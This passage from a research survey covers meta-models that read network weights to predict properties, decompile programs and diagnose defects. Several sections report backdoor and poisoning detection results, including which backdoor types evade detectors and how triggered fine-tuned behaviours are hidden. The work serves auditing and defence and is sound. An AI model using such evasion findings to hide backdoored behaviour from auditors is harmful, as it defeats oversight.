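How well an encoder rebuilt a network's weights was a poor guide to how useful its vectors were. On a zoo of networks with 100 weights each, an encoder trained only to rebuild reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.96 for the weights, but a linear predictor of the networks' accuracy from its vectors reached only 0.69. Adding the contrastive task lowered the FVE for the weights to 0.84 and raised it for accuracy to 0.90. Without reordered copies of the networks as augmentation, performance on unseen networks collapsed after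 a few passes through the data. Natural language autoencoders show a similar trade-off between reconstruction and usefulness, with some useful content disappearing as reconstruction improves.

The next table covers image classifiers with 4,970 weights each, trained on handwritten digits. "Statistics" are simple summaries of each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights. For the last column, Dordevic trained a meta-model of the same architecture directly on each question.

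| Question | Raw weights | Statistics | Hyper-representations | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (FVE) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Length of training (FVE) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Learning rate (FVE) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Share of data used (FVE) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Optimiser (% correct) | 77 | 65 | 66 | 99.7 |

The hyper-representations beat the simple statistics on every prediction task, but direct training did better still, so a frozen self-supervised encoder is not the best choice when labels are plentiful. The raw weights may have predicted the optimiser well because all the networks in this zoo started from the same random seed, which makes some settings easy to recognise from the weights. In a similar zoo, a linear predictor on the raw weights identified the initialisation method 88% of the time with a fixed seed and 38% of the time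 with random seeds.

The encoders also transferred poorly to networks trained on other data. Schürholt and colleagues used them to rank networks by the drop in accuracy from training to test images. The rank correlation was between 0.35 and 0.56 within a zoo, but usually far lower across zoos. For an encoder trained on the digit networks, it fell from 0.36 to 0.02 on networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

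Dordevic tested pretraining more directly, with a task called masked weight modelling. The meta-model received a network's weights in chunks of eight, with about a fifth of the chunks blanked out, and had to predict the missing weights. For the first 80 or so passes through the data, it predicted little more than the average weight. Then the error dropped suddenly, and the FVE for the missing weights eventually reached 0.53. Replacing the missing weights with its predictions lowered the target networks' accuracy from 94% to 68%, but using average or random values lowered it much further.

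Pretraining then improved the predictions for almost all the questions about accuracy and training settings. It helped most when few networks were labelled, as would be the case with explanations. The results were mixed on one task, in which each target had learned nine of the ten digits and the meta-model had to name the missing one. Without pretraining, the meta-model was right 94% of the time when the targets' outputs were always in numerical order, and 38% of the time when Dordevic shuffled them (a random guess would be right 10% of the time). The gap suggests that most of the accuracy on ordered outputs came from a regular pattern in the last layer. Pretraining lowered accuracy on the ordered version, though it helped on the shuffled one.

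### Emulating the target

An encoder can learn a target's training settings without learning what the target computes. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, therefore trained their encoders by emulation. A second network, the emulator $A$, receives the vector $\phi(\theta)$ and an input $x$, and has to give the same output as the target. Training minimises

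$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\sum_{x} L\big(A(x,\phi(\theta)),\, f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The vector had only 16 entries, so it had to summarise the target's behaviour very briefly.

The targets were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Each had two layers of 32 units. A thousand of them were trained to generate strings in simple artificial languages, where the number of b's, c's and d's depends on the number of a's. In one language, for instance, a valid string has one more b than it has a's, one fewer c and two more d's, as in "abbddd". Another thousand classified handwritten digits rotated by a different angle for each network.

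Herrmann and colleagues compared six encoders. Four read the target network's weights. The other two instead probe the target by sending it inputs and encoding its outputs. Fixed probing sends every target the same learned inputs, while interactive probing chooses each input based on the earlier outputs.

| Encoder | Unaffected by neuron order | Can represent any function of the weights | Emulation loss, languages | Emulation loss, digits |
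|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | Yes | No | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Flattened weights | No | Yes | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Transformer, one token per neuron | No | Yes | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | Yes | Yes | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probing | Yes | No | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Interactive probing | Yes | No | 0.015 | 0.017 |

DWSNet has both desired theoretical properties, but on the language tasks it did no better than flattened weights with augmentation. Both probing encoders beat every encoder that took the weights as input, and only interactive probing let the emulator generate the languages well. Interactive probing was also clearly the best at identifying which language a network had learned, including languages held out from the encoder's training. DWSNet was the most consistent at predicting accuracy and the stage of training.

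This result weakens the case for weight reading. A probing encoder can simply run the target network, while a weight reader has to learn how to carry out the target's computation. But probing can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways, and it would reveal a backdoor only if one of the probe inputs happened to contain the trigger.

The difficulty of emulation also depends on how the networks in the zoo differ. Herrmann and colleagues point out that if the networks differ only superficially, an encoder can emulate them all by recording those differences. They regard successful emulation as necessary for a good representation but not sufficient.

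### Naming what a network recognises

Atkinson asked a question closer to interpretation, which was whether a meta-model can tell what a network has learned to recognise. The target networks were copies of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 1.2 million weights. Atkinson reset the last 400,000 weights of each copy and retrained them to distinguish one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from all the others. Atkinson kept the early layers the same so that the new weights would build on a shared set of visual features.

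There were 60,000 targets, and the meta-model was a transformer with 400 million weights. Without augmentation, it overfitted quickly, and the correct class was among its top ten guesses for 47% of new targets. Augmentation with up to 400 reordered copies of each target raised this to 86.2%, and the top guess was correct for 71.3%. Random guessing would put the correct class in the top ten 1% of the time and first 0.1% of the time.

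Atkinson then trained some targets to recognise two classes instead of one. A meta-model that had learned how the weights produce the behaviour should rank those two classes highest.

| | Top 2 guesses | Top 10 guesses | Top 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain at least one of the classes | 29% | 56% | 93% |
| The same, by chance | 0.4% | 2% | 19% |
| Contain both classes | 1.4% | 8% | 46% |
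| The same, by chance | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 1% |

The results are far above chance, so some of what it learned transfers. But after a very small change in the task, its top two guesses included at least one of the classes only 29% of the time.

Atkinson also ran a form of shuffled-weight control, reordering the neurons in a layer without moving their connections in the next layer to match, as in the faulty swap that turned 18 into 14. This scrambles the target's behaviour but leaves each layer's overall statistics intact. With one layer scrambled, the meta-model still did much better than chance, so part of its success came from statistics that don't depend on how the layers work together. Its accuracy fell with each further layer scrambled, so it was not relying on those statistics alone.

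In a small language experiment, each target network had 5,000 weights and had learned to accept either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of a's. A meta-model with 3 million weights could tell the two kinds of target apart, but it needed data from more than 100,000 targets to do this well. In 2024 Atkinson noted that every meta-model so far had been larger than its targets, and that nobody knew whether a smaller one could work.

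### Larger and more varied targets

Training a new model zoo for every architecture becomes impractical as the target networks grow. Using networks that others have trained was difficult because earlier encoders normalised the weights or the loss layer by layer, which requires all the networks to have the same layers (*The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, 2025).

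Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, removed this requirement by normalising the loss for the chunks of weights in each training batch. They trained one encoder and decoder on 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models contained 171 billion weights in total, and the largest had about 1.3 billion. The larger version of the encoder and decoder had only about 900 million weights, but it could train on bigger models because it processed their weights in chunks. Each training step used 512 chunks of 230 weights from each model, or about 118,000 weights.

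Nearly a third of these varied models had no recorded architecture. The researchers could not know which reorderings of those models' weights would leave their behavior unchanged, so they dropped the permutation augmentation. They then tested the encoder on ResNet-18 networks, which are standard image classifiers with about 12 million weights each. The table gives the FVE for predicting a network's accuracy.

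| Data the networks had learned | Encoder trained on a matching or similar zoo | Encoder trained on Hugging Face models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.95–0.96 | 0.90 |

These targets are over 2,000 times larger than those of 2021, and the scores remain fairly high. But the test set included networks from the first to the twenty-fifth pass through the training data, and distinguishing barely trained networks from finished ones probably accounts for part of the high scores. The researchers also based each prediction on the average of the vectors for all of a network's chunks. An average suits a general property like accuracy, but a backdoor in a few neurons might hardly affect it.

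Falk and colleagues were mainly interested in generating weights. Their decoder produced starting weights for 25 architectures. After five passes through the ImageNet data, networks trained from these weights averaged 60% accuracy, compared with 40% for networks trained from random weights. Before that training, most of the generated networks performed close to chance. The decoder had evidently learned roughly what useful weights look like, but not precisely enough for a working network.

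In their survey, Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have validated most of these methods only on small or medium-sized networks. Work on transformers and image generators usually covers only part of the weights or uses partly trained networks. Among other directions, they suggest working with a large model's adapters instead of its full weights.

### From a property to an explanation

Even a perfect version of Atkinson's meta-model would only choose from 1,000 classes that the experimenter had listed. If a target had learned something else, such as a backdoor, the meta-model would still name one of those classes. Emulation has no such list, but a person can't read what it produces, which is a vector of 16 numbers and a second network that behaves like the first. An explanation has to be open-ended and readable, and correct explanations to train on are much harder to compute. Atkinson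 points out that researchers would not need a meta-model if they already knew the answer for the networks they care about. They have to train it on networks where they put the answer in themselves, and hope that it generalises.

*Imprint Reader* (2026) applies this strategy to changes in weights. The system receives the weight update from a model's further training and describes in ordinary language which facts or behaviours changed. Its tests include updates that change nothing and random changes to the weights, to check whether it reports a change when there is nothing to describe. Other researchers have trained meta-models to recover the program that a network's weights implement, or to learn to simulate a network and then diagnose it. Ahmed notes that Weight Oracles reached up to 99% accuracy at the simulation step on held-out data from small transformers.

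## Models trained to turn weights into programs or diagnoses

Researchers who lack correct explanations for trained networks can build networks whose explanations they already know. They write small programs, build a network that runs each one, and train another network to recover the programs from the weights. Each program is the correct answer for its network, and a computer can generate as many pairs of programs and networks as the training needs.

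### Compiling programs into weights

The compiler described in *Tracr* (2023) turns programs written in the language RASP into transformer weights. Every RASP operation corresponds to something that attention heads and MLPs can do. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, works through a program that counts how often each letter of a word occurs in that word. For "hello" it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The Select operation marks every pair of positions that hold the same letter, and SelectorWidth counts the marks for each position.

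Tracr works out which values each step can produce and gives every value its own direction in the residual stream. One direction means "the letter here is h", for example, and another means "the count here is 2". An attention head then does the comparison. If a letter occurs $c$ times, each of its positions attends equally to the $c$ copies and to one extra position that always matches. The head outputs the share of attention that goes to the extra position,

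$$\frac{1}{c+1},$$

which is 1/2 for "h" and 1/3 for "l". An MLP converts 1/2 into the direction for a count of 1, and 1/3 into the direction for a count of 2. Tracr sets all these weights by rule, without any training, so compiling is fast. Baker generated random programs and compiled about 55 of them per second.

### Recovering the program

Atkinson mentions that in 2023 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a meta-model to generate RASP code from compiled networks. Baker, whose thesis Langosco co-supervised, trained decompilers on three kinds of network, each more like an ordinary network than the last. The first kind was Tracr's unmodified output. For the second, Baker trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlap. For the third, Baker trained every weight from a random start, using a compiled network as the teacher.

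| Target networks | Number for training | Tokens correct | Programs with at least 70% of tokens correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 58% | 0.4% |
| Compiled and compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Trained to imitate a compiled network | 71,000 | 60% | 8% | 0.0% |

A program had up to 15 lines, and the decompiler predicted five tokens for each line: the operation, up to three arguments and the name of the result. Accuracy falls as the networks become more realistic, but the training sets also shrink, because each compressed or trained network took minutes to make, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the drop. The networks in the last row are still easier to decompile than ordinary ones, because each of their blocks was trained to reproduce the output of the matching block in the teacher.

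Many of the errors involved operations that apply a simple function to every value. Tracr merges the MLPs of operations that can run at the same time, and the decompiler often missed one of the merged operations. The scoring exaggerated these errors because, if the decompiler left out one line, every later line was out of place and counted as wrong.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, got much better results on compiled networks. They trained their decompiler on 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. It generated each program one token at a time, using the tokens it had already generated, whereas Baker's predicted the whole program at once. It exactly reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs. Its output compiled 91% of the time, and 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals. In one of these, it wrote the absolute value of $x$ where the original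 had "$x$ if $x > 0$, else 0", which is equivalent there because $x$ was a count and could not be negative.

However, a decompiled program can match the target's outputs and still describe a different computation. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% had identical code. Thurnherr and Riesen also concede that their programs are not really readable, since a person may need several minutes to work out what even a short one does.

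### Why compiled weights are easier

A compiled network's weight matrices are mostly zeros, with regular patterns in the remaining numbers, whereas training produces dense matrices with no visible order. Baker points out that somebody could write a fixed procedure to reverse Tracr, so a learned decompiler is worth the effort only if it also works on other networks. *Weights to Code* says superposition makes it harder to recover programs from ordinary transformers, because overlapping features are hard to turn back into separate variables. It proposes a new type of transformer that is easier to convert, but this doesn't help with existing models.

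Better test cases exist between these extremes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that translates compiled transformers into ones whose weights have the same distribution as trained weights. The Tracr paper recommends treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool.

It was also unclear whether trained transformers contain short programs for a decompiler to find. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) shows that some do. Its method doesn't train a decompiler, but rewrites a small trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program and then uses causal interventions to find a small part that is sufficient. For four simple tasks, such as finding the most frequent character in a string, the short programs kept more than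 90% of the original model's performance. A June 2026 summary of the project reports limited success in shortening the programs of models that had not learned to handle inputs longer than those in their training. Those models may not contain a simple program, in which case a decompiler could not produce one that is both short and accurate.

### Simulating a network from its weights

In the first phase of *Weight Oracles*, Kabra and colleagues tested whether a language model could use another network's weights to predict that network's behavior, rather than to write a program. The explainer was Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion weights. Each target was a one-layer transformer with an 8-dimensional residual stream and 16 MLP neurons, trained on a random assignment of tokens to ten classes.

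The weights enter the explainer's prompt much as activations enter an activation oracle's. A learned linear map turns each row of a weight matrix, which has 8 or 16 numbers, into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the same size as the explainer's token vectors. The researchers then add a learned vector that marks which matrix the row came from. Every training step used new targets, so the explainer could not succeed by memorising them.

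Most of a transformer's computation consists of dot products between rows of weights and an activation vector, so the researchers trained the explainer on these first. Given a matrix and a vector, it had to identify which of ten rows had the largest dot product with the vector. Accuracy stayed at 10%, the chance rate, for about 2,000 steps, then rose abruptly to about 92%. Without the vectors marking the source of each row, the explainer never learned the task, because it could not distinguish the weights from the activation.

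The next task was to simulate a whole MLP in one pass. The MLP takes the stream vector $h$ and produces

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h),$$

where GELU is a smooth version of $\max(0, x)$. Accuracy stopped at 45% and stayed there. The reason is the first term. It makes $h_{\text{out}}$ resemble $h$, and $h$ was in the explainer's prompt. A classifier that used only $h$ and ignored the MLP's weights was right 45.1% of the time. The explainer had evidently learned the same shortcut. Getting further required chaining several dot products with a nonlinear step between them, and it did not learn to do this in a single pass.

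Kabra and colleagues therefore split the computation. To simulate one run of the target, the explainer runs five times, each time multiplying an activation by one set of weights. Ordinary code does the rest, including GELU, the normalisation and the addition of $h$. They also trained the explainer in stages, starting with random matrices and ending with real targets. When it reached the real targets, it was already 88% to 93% accurate on ones it had never seen, and it was 99% accurate by the end of training.

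Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that a computer can do these multiplications trivially. They wanted to know whether a language model can learn to operate on weights in its prompt, and the 99% shows that it can. But the code supplies the order of the steps and everything that connects them, so the result is not evidence that the explainer understands how a transformer works. (Ahmed tests what a general-purpose model can do with neither the training nor the code.)

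### Diagnosing backdoors after training on harmless defects

In the second phase, the language model answers questions about a target's condition. Kabra and colleagues trained it on about 4,400 small transformers, most of which had a deliberate but harmless defect, such as neurons set to zero, noise in the weights, or attention weights that were too large. The language model learned to answer 17 fixed questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", by choosing from a fixed list of short answers. None of the training networks had a backdoor.

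The test used 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. The oracle answered 13 of the questions about each network, and the researchers combined the answers into one score that rises with each suspicious answer. A typical clean network scored −55.5. One backdoored network scored +93.5 because the oracle's answers were that its attention weights were large and that it had probably learned a shortcut for a specific input. Another backdoor had hardly changed the weights, and the oracle missed it, giving that network a score of −56.5.

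On the simplest type of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93. However, the backdoors in the test were similar to one of the harmless defects in the training data, which made a particular token push the prediction towards a particular class wherever it appeared. Every test backdoor also linked a single token to a single class, but was meant to act as a hidden trigger. Kabra and colleagues name this defect as the closest thing to a backdoor in the training data.

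The AUROC fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The table compares the oracle with a hand-made statistic that measures how strong and concentrated certain attention weights are.

| Type of backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Oracle | Oracle started from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, acting through attention | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Trained to look normal to simple detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
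| Mostly bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Much fainter, and less reliable for the attacker | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The statistic works well on backdoors that leave the trace it measures, but does no better than guessing on the other two types. The oracle does better than guessing on every type, which matters to a defender who doesn't know which type to expect. It is less clear whether the oracle is better on the standard type. In the separate test with only that type, the oracle scored 0.93 and the best statistic 0.75, but in the mixture the statistic scored higher. Test sets of 100 networks are too small for differences of this size to be reliable.

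The last column is for an oracle whose weight-reading parts came from the first-phase simulator. It did worse overall than an oracle trained from scratch, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.81. Kabra and colleagues explain that the simulator had learned to compute dot products, while most of the diagnostic questions concern general properties of the weights, such as their size, that don't require running the network. Starting from the simulator helped with questions about the attention pathway, and so with standard backdoors. On the two types that leave little trace in that pathway, the score dropped almost to chance.

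Detectors trained on real backdoors can be more accurate on familiar attacks. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. It was over 99% accurate when the test backdoors used the same kind of trigger as those in training, but had only "some success" with other kinds. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses a simpler method, a linear classifier trained on the weights of clean and poisoned models. Unlike the oracle, both methods need backdoored networks to train on.

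It is unclear whether the oracle needs to be a language model. Kabra and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the oracle's internal activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 using the early layers alone, which they compare to the performance of the hand-made statistics, and 0.93 using the final layers. They did not test a smaller detector trained on the same harmless defects. If one did as well, the questions and answers would make the result easier to read without improving detection.

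### How many alarms are right

The setting that catches 94% of the simplest backdoors also flags 20% of clean networks, and how useful that is depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has one, and that an auditor checks 10,000 models. The oracle flags 94 of the 100 backdoored models, but also 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

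$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.01}{0.94 \times 0.01 + 0.20 \times 0.99} = \frac{94}{2{,}074} \approx 4.5\%.$$

More than 95% of the alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be right, the oracle would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean models while still catching 94% of the backdoors. A set of 50 clean networks is too small to measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm gives a rate of 2%.

An auditor could still use the oracle to decide which models to examine first. It would flag 2,074 of the 10,000 models and miss 6 of the 100 backdoors. Of the other 7,926 models, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have a backdoor. But this calculation assumes the simplest type of backdoor, and an attacker who knew about the oracle would choose another type.

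### Asking a fine-tuned model what changed

An auditor who learns that a model probably has a backdoor also wants to know what the backdoor does. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) answer this kind of question for fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further on new data. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a single adapter instead of putting weights into a prompt. The adapter can be attached to any fine-tuned version of a given model and makes that version describe how it has changed.

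To train the adapter $A$, the researchers make many fine-tuned versions $M_i$ of the same model, each with a known change $y_i$. They attach $A$ to each version, ask a question $q$, and train $A$ to make the correct answer more likely:

$$\min_A\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q).$$

Here $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter attached. Because the same adapter has to work for every version, it has to bring out what each one learned in fine-tuning rather than memorise one answer.

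In the main experiment, each fine-tuned version of a model had a favourite topic, such as basketball, which it mentioned only if the prompt contained a secret code. The researchers made 4,760 versions with different topics and kept 100 for testing. A language model graded the answers to "What topic were you trained on?" from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another language model read the fine-tuned model's replies to 20 ordinary questions and guessed the topic, scoring 1.38. It did about as well as the adapter only when the questions included the secret code, which a real auditor would not have.

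The adapter also worked on trigger types that were absent from its training, with scores of 4.58 and 4.66. All the model versions used in training had very small weight changes, but the adapter also did well on larger changes. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, the results stayed strong for Gemma3-4B but were weaker for Qwen3-4B.

In a second experiment, each version was trained on 100 invented news stories that all expanded on the same headline. A new adapter was trained to recover the headline, a harder task because the headline never appeared in the stories. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

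But neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as no adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training data. The lack of transfer is a serious limit for auditing, because an auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to look for doesn't know which adapter to train. Real fine-tuning also tends to change many behaviours at once, whereas each test version had only one changed behaviour.

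The method also failed to find the triggers. Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the three-digit secret code, and it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that naming the behaviour may be easier than naming what triggers it. They compare the problem to a short computer program that returns "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Reading the program shows that it can return "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could take impractically long. They call this explanation partly speculative.

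Goel and colleagues also leave open whether the adapter actually reads the weights. The fine-tuned model runs when it answers, so the adapter may instead be picking up traces of the topic in the model's activations. The work on activation differences makes this plausible, since natural language autoencoders found secret words in the fixed text before the user's prompt. For an auditor, the distinction matters less than whether the answers are right, but an adapter that depends on activations might miss a backdoor that leaves no trace in them until its trigger appears.

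### From two thousand weights to billions

The weight oracle was about 1.5 million times larger than its targets, which had about 2,000 weights each, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled, and they say the method can't be applied to large modern models unless this ratio falls a great deal.

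Prompt length is another obstacle. *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and a prompt limit of 131,072 tokens. An oracle with the same limit could read 0.0016% of those weights at one weight per token, or 6.7% at 4,096 weights per token. Even at the higher rate, the whole model would be about 15 times too long for the prompt. Packing more numbers into each token also makes it harder for the attention layers to pick out the few that matter. Kabra and colleagues expect that inserting every row of weights will require too much computation beyond a few million weights.

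Diff Interpretation Tuning avoids this problem because the model uses the weights in its own computation, so nothing has to read them as a list. This let it work on models with 4 billion weights. It describes only what fine-tuning changed. Goel and colleagues ask whether a larger version could answer questions about the original model, such as which of its behaviours would most worry its creators, but they haven't tested this.

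Training data will be a problem at larger scales too, because an oracle for full-sized language models would need many such models with known properties, and each one is expensive to train. *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* proposes training models to follow randomly generated flow charts, then training the oracle to recover each flow chart from the weights. This would extend the Tracr approach to weights that come from ordinary training. Kabra and colleagues suggest compressing the weights before giving them to the oracle, but nobody has checked whether traces of a backdoor would survive the compression.

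## General-purpose language models reading raw weights

The weight readers in the previous section needed special training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that a general-purpose language model can read small networks without such training. The researchers pasted all 17,253 weights of a network into a prompt as text, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered with 99% confidence that the network played the video game Breakout. They use the term "weight-space programming" for reading a network's weights, editing them, and writing a working network from scratch.

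### With and without code

The experiments gave Astra very different kinds of access. For the games, it had only the text. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) quotes the prompt, an instruction to answer in a single reply without code or a calculator. Other experiments let Astra analyse the weights with Python, and some also let it run the target. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the developer Matthew Honnibal, who found that only three experiments used raw weights alone and that every experiment on a language model allowed Python.

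In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the results by the strength of their evidence. Astra named the right game for four game-playing networks and the right shape for three small image generators that each draw one shape. Maier considers this weak evidence, partly because there are only seven answers. In the image generators, the last layer maps hidden units to pixels, so its weights look much like the picture. Even so, Astra described the shapes as outlines, although the networks draw them filled.

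In the tests with Python, the targets were three small language models that predict text one character at a time, with their input and output layers removed. Astra correctly identified which of three languages each model had learned in all six attempts, though its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. It also had to list the copying heads, which are attention heads that repeat earlier text, and its lists exactly matched the measured heads in all three models. It found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method that Elhage and colleagues had published and the prompt did not mention. Astra may have remembered the method, but it could hardly have known the copying heads in advance because the models were newly trained.

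Astra failed in all four attempts to tell a sycophantic language model from an ordinary one by its weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. In the best-known experiment, Astra could run the target, Qwen3.5-0.8B, up to 50 times. It found a direction that made the model repeat itself, and removing that direction cut the share of answers that reached the length limit from 93% to 33%. The diagnosis seems to have been right, but Astra had seen the model's behaviour as well as its weights.

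### How much the first layer gives away

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the experiments in three days. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in 12 of 12 attempts, three for each network. On the image generators, Astra was right in 9 of 9 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 8 of 9. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling leaves the prompt, the layer sizes and the individual numbers the same, so the models must have used the arrangement of the weights.

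Without this control, a score can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but it did about as well on shuffled weights (4 of 14). It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. A few successes can also mislead. Willison ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop, and it named all three games correctly, taking about an hour for each. In the replication, the same model was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights, so it does get something from the weights, but much less reliably than the three successes suggest.

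What Astra reads is mostly the first layer. The input to each game network is a grid of 10 by 10 cells with five channels, and the prompt says what each channel shows, such as the agent or the obstacles. These 500 inputs connect to 32 hidden units, which accounts for 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) computes the size of the weights that leave cell $(i,j)$ of channel $c$,

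$$n_{c,i,j} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{32} w_{c,i,j,k}^2},$$

and draws the results as a heatmap. The agent in Breakout appears as a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and Pac-Man's maze is plainly visible. Goedecke thinks that a person could name at least three of the four games from these pictures. They come about because training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If an object never enters a cell, that input is always zero and its weights stay near their small starting values. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object has been.

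To test whether Astra reads more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked it about each one three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed | Name it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards | The ship fires the hazards | Frogger, all three times |
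| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes, some of them dangerous | The agent hits a mole by choosing the action "do nothing" | Whac-A-Mole, all three times |
| A shooter moves along the middle row | In one run, "up" and "down" fire at targets | A missed shot comes back around the screen | A shooting gallery once, Asterix-like twice |

Astra could not have seen these networks before, and some details show that it was reading them. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network with much less training relied on only six holes, and Astra located the same six, though it misidentified the game as a treasure hunt. Astra succeeded with the shooter in only one run of three, at 64% confidence. In that run, it found that the agent never leaves its row although "up" and "down" have strong weights, and inferred that the two actions must do something else. Astra usually identified where things were but not how the game worked, which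 an auditor would care about most.

### Decompiling a network that a model wrote

Language models did much better on a network that Astra had written itself. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Claude Opus 5.5 and to Astra, working separately, and asked each to translate it into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or any of its layers. In all 49,189 game states tested, both programs chose the same move as the network. The two models also agreed on how the network works. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and none respond to the bricks. The second layer moves the paddle to the predicted column.

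Both models read the whole computation exactly, and they didn't depend on recognising Breakout. When the researchers withheld all information about the game, the models still produced programs that matched the network's outputs in every board situation. But the network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and many are so large that the units work as on/off switches. In an ordinary trained network for the same game, nearly all the weights are non-zero, with a median size of 0.08. Astra had in effect compiled a program into weights, as Tracr does, and recovering programs from compiled weights was already easier than recovering them from trained weights.

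### Which of two models is poisoned?

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could audit language models by reading their weights as text, without running any code. In the first two tests, it was given a clean model with 190 million weights and a poisoned one, which writes gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. In the others, it was given the original Qwen3.5-0.8B and two adapters for it. A random guess would be right half the time.

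| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by further training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes the model always lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so only the results in the first and third rows are evidence of detection. But even those come from very few models, since all ten runs in the first row used the same pair and the 32 runs in the third used only four adapters in different arrangements.

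Astra never found a trigger or described the harmful behaviour correctly. In the first test, it noticed that a few reserved tokens, which hardly ever occur in text, had trained embeddings in one model and untouched ones in the other. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra therefore chose the right model by misinterpreting a real trace of the attack, and a different attack might not leave one like it. In the second test, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early.

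### What reordered labels reveal

If a model recognises familiar networks instead of reading them, it should fail when a network is unfamiliar or when a familiar one has been altered. Ahmed tested both cases with Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. Opus had recognised the CIFAR-10 classifiers partly from a pattern in the last layer that separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Ahmed moved the vehicle classes and their weights from their standard positions, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was as accurate as before once the labels were renumbered to match.

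Opus found the vehicle group at its new position but named the classes as if they were still in their original order. It labeled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It noted that its "cat" and "dog" outputs behaved strangely for such similar animals, but did not raise the possibility that the order had changed.

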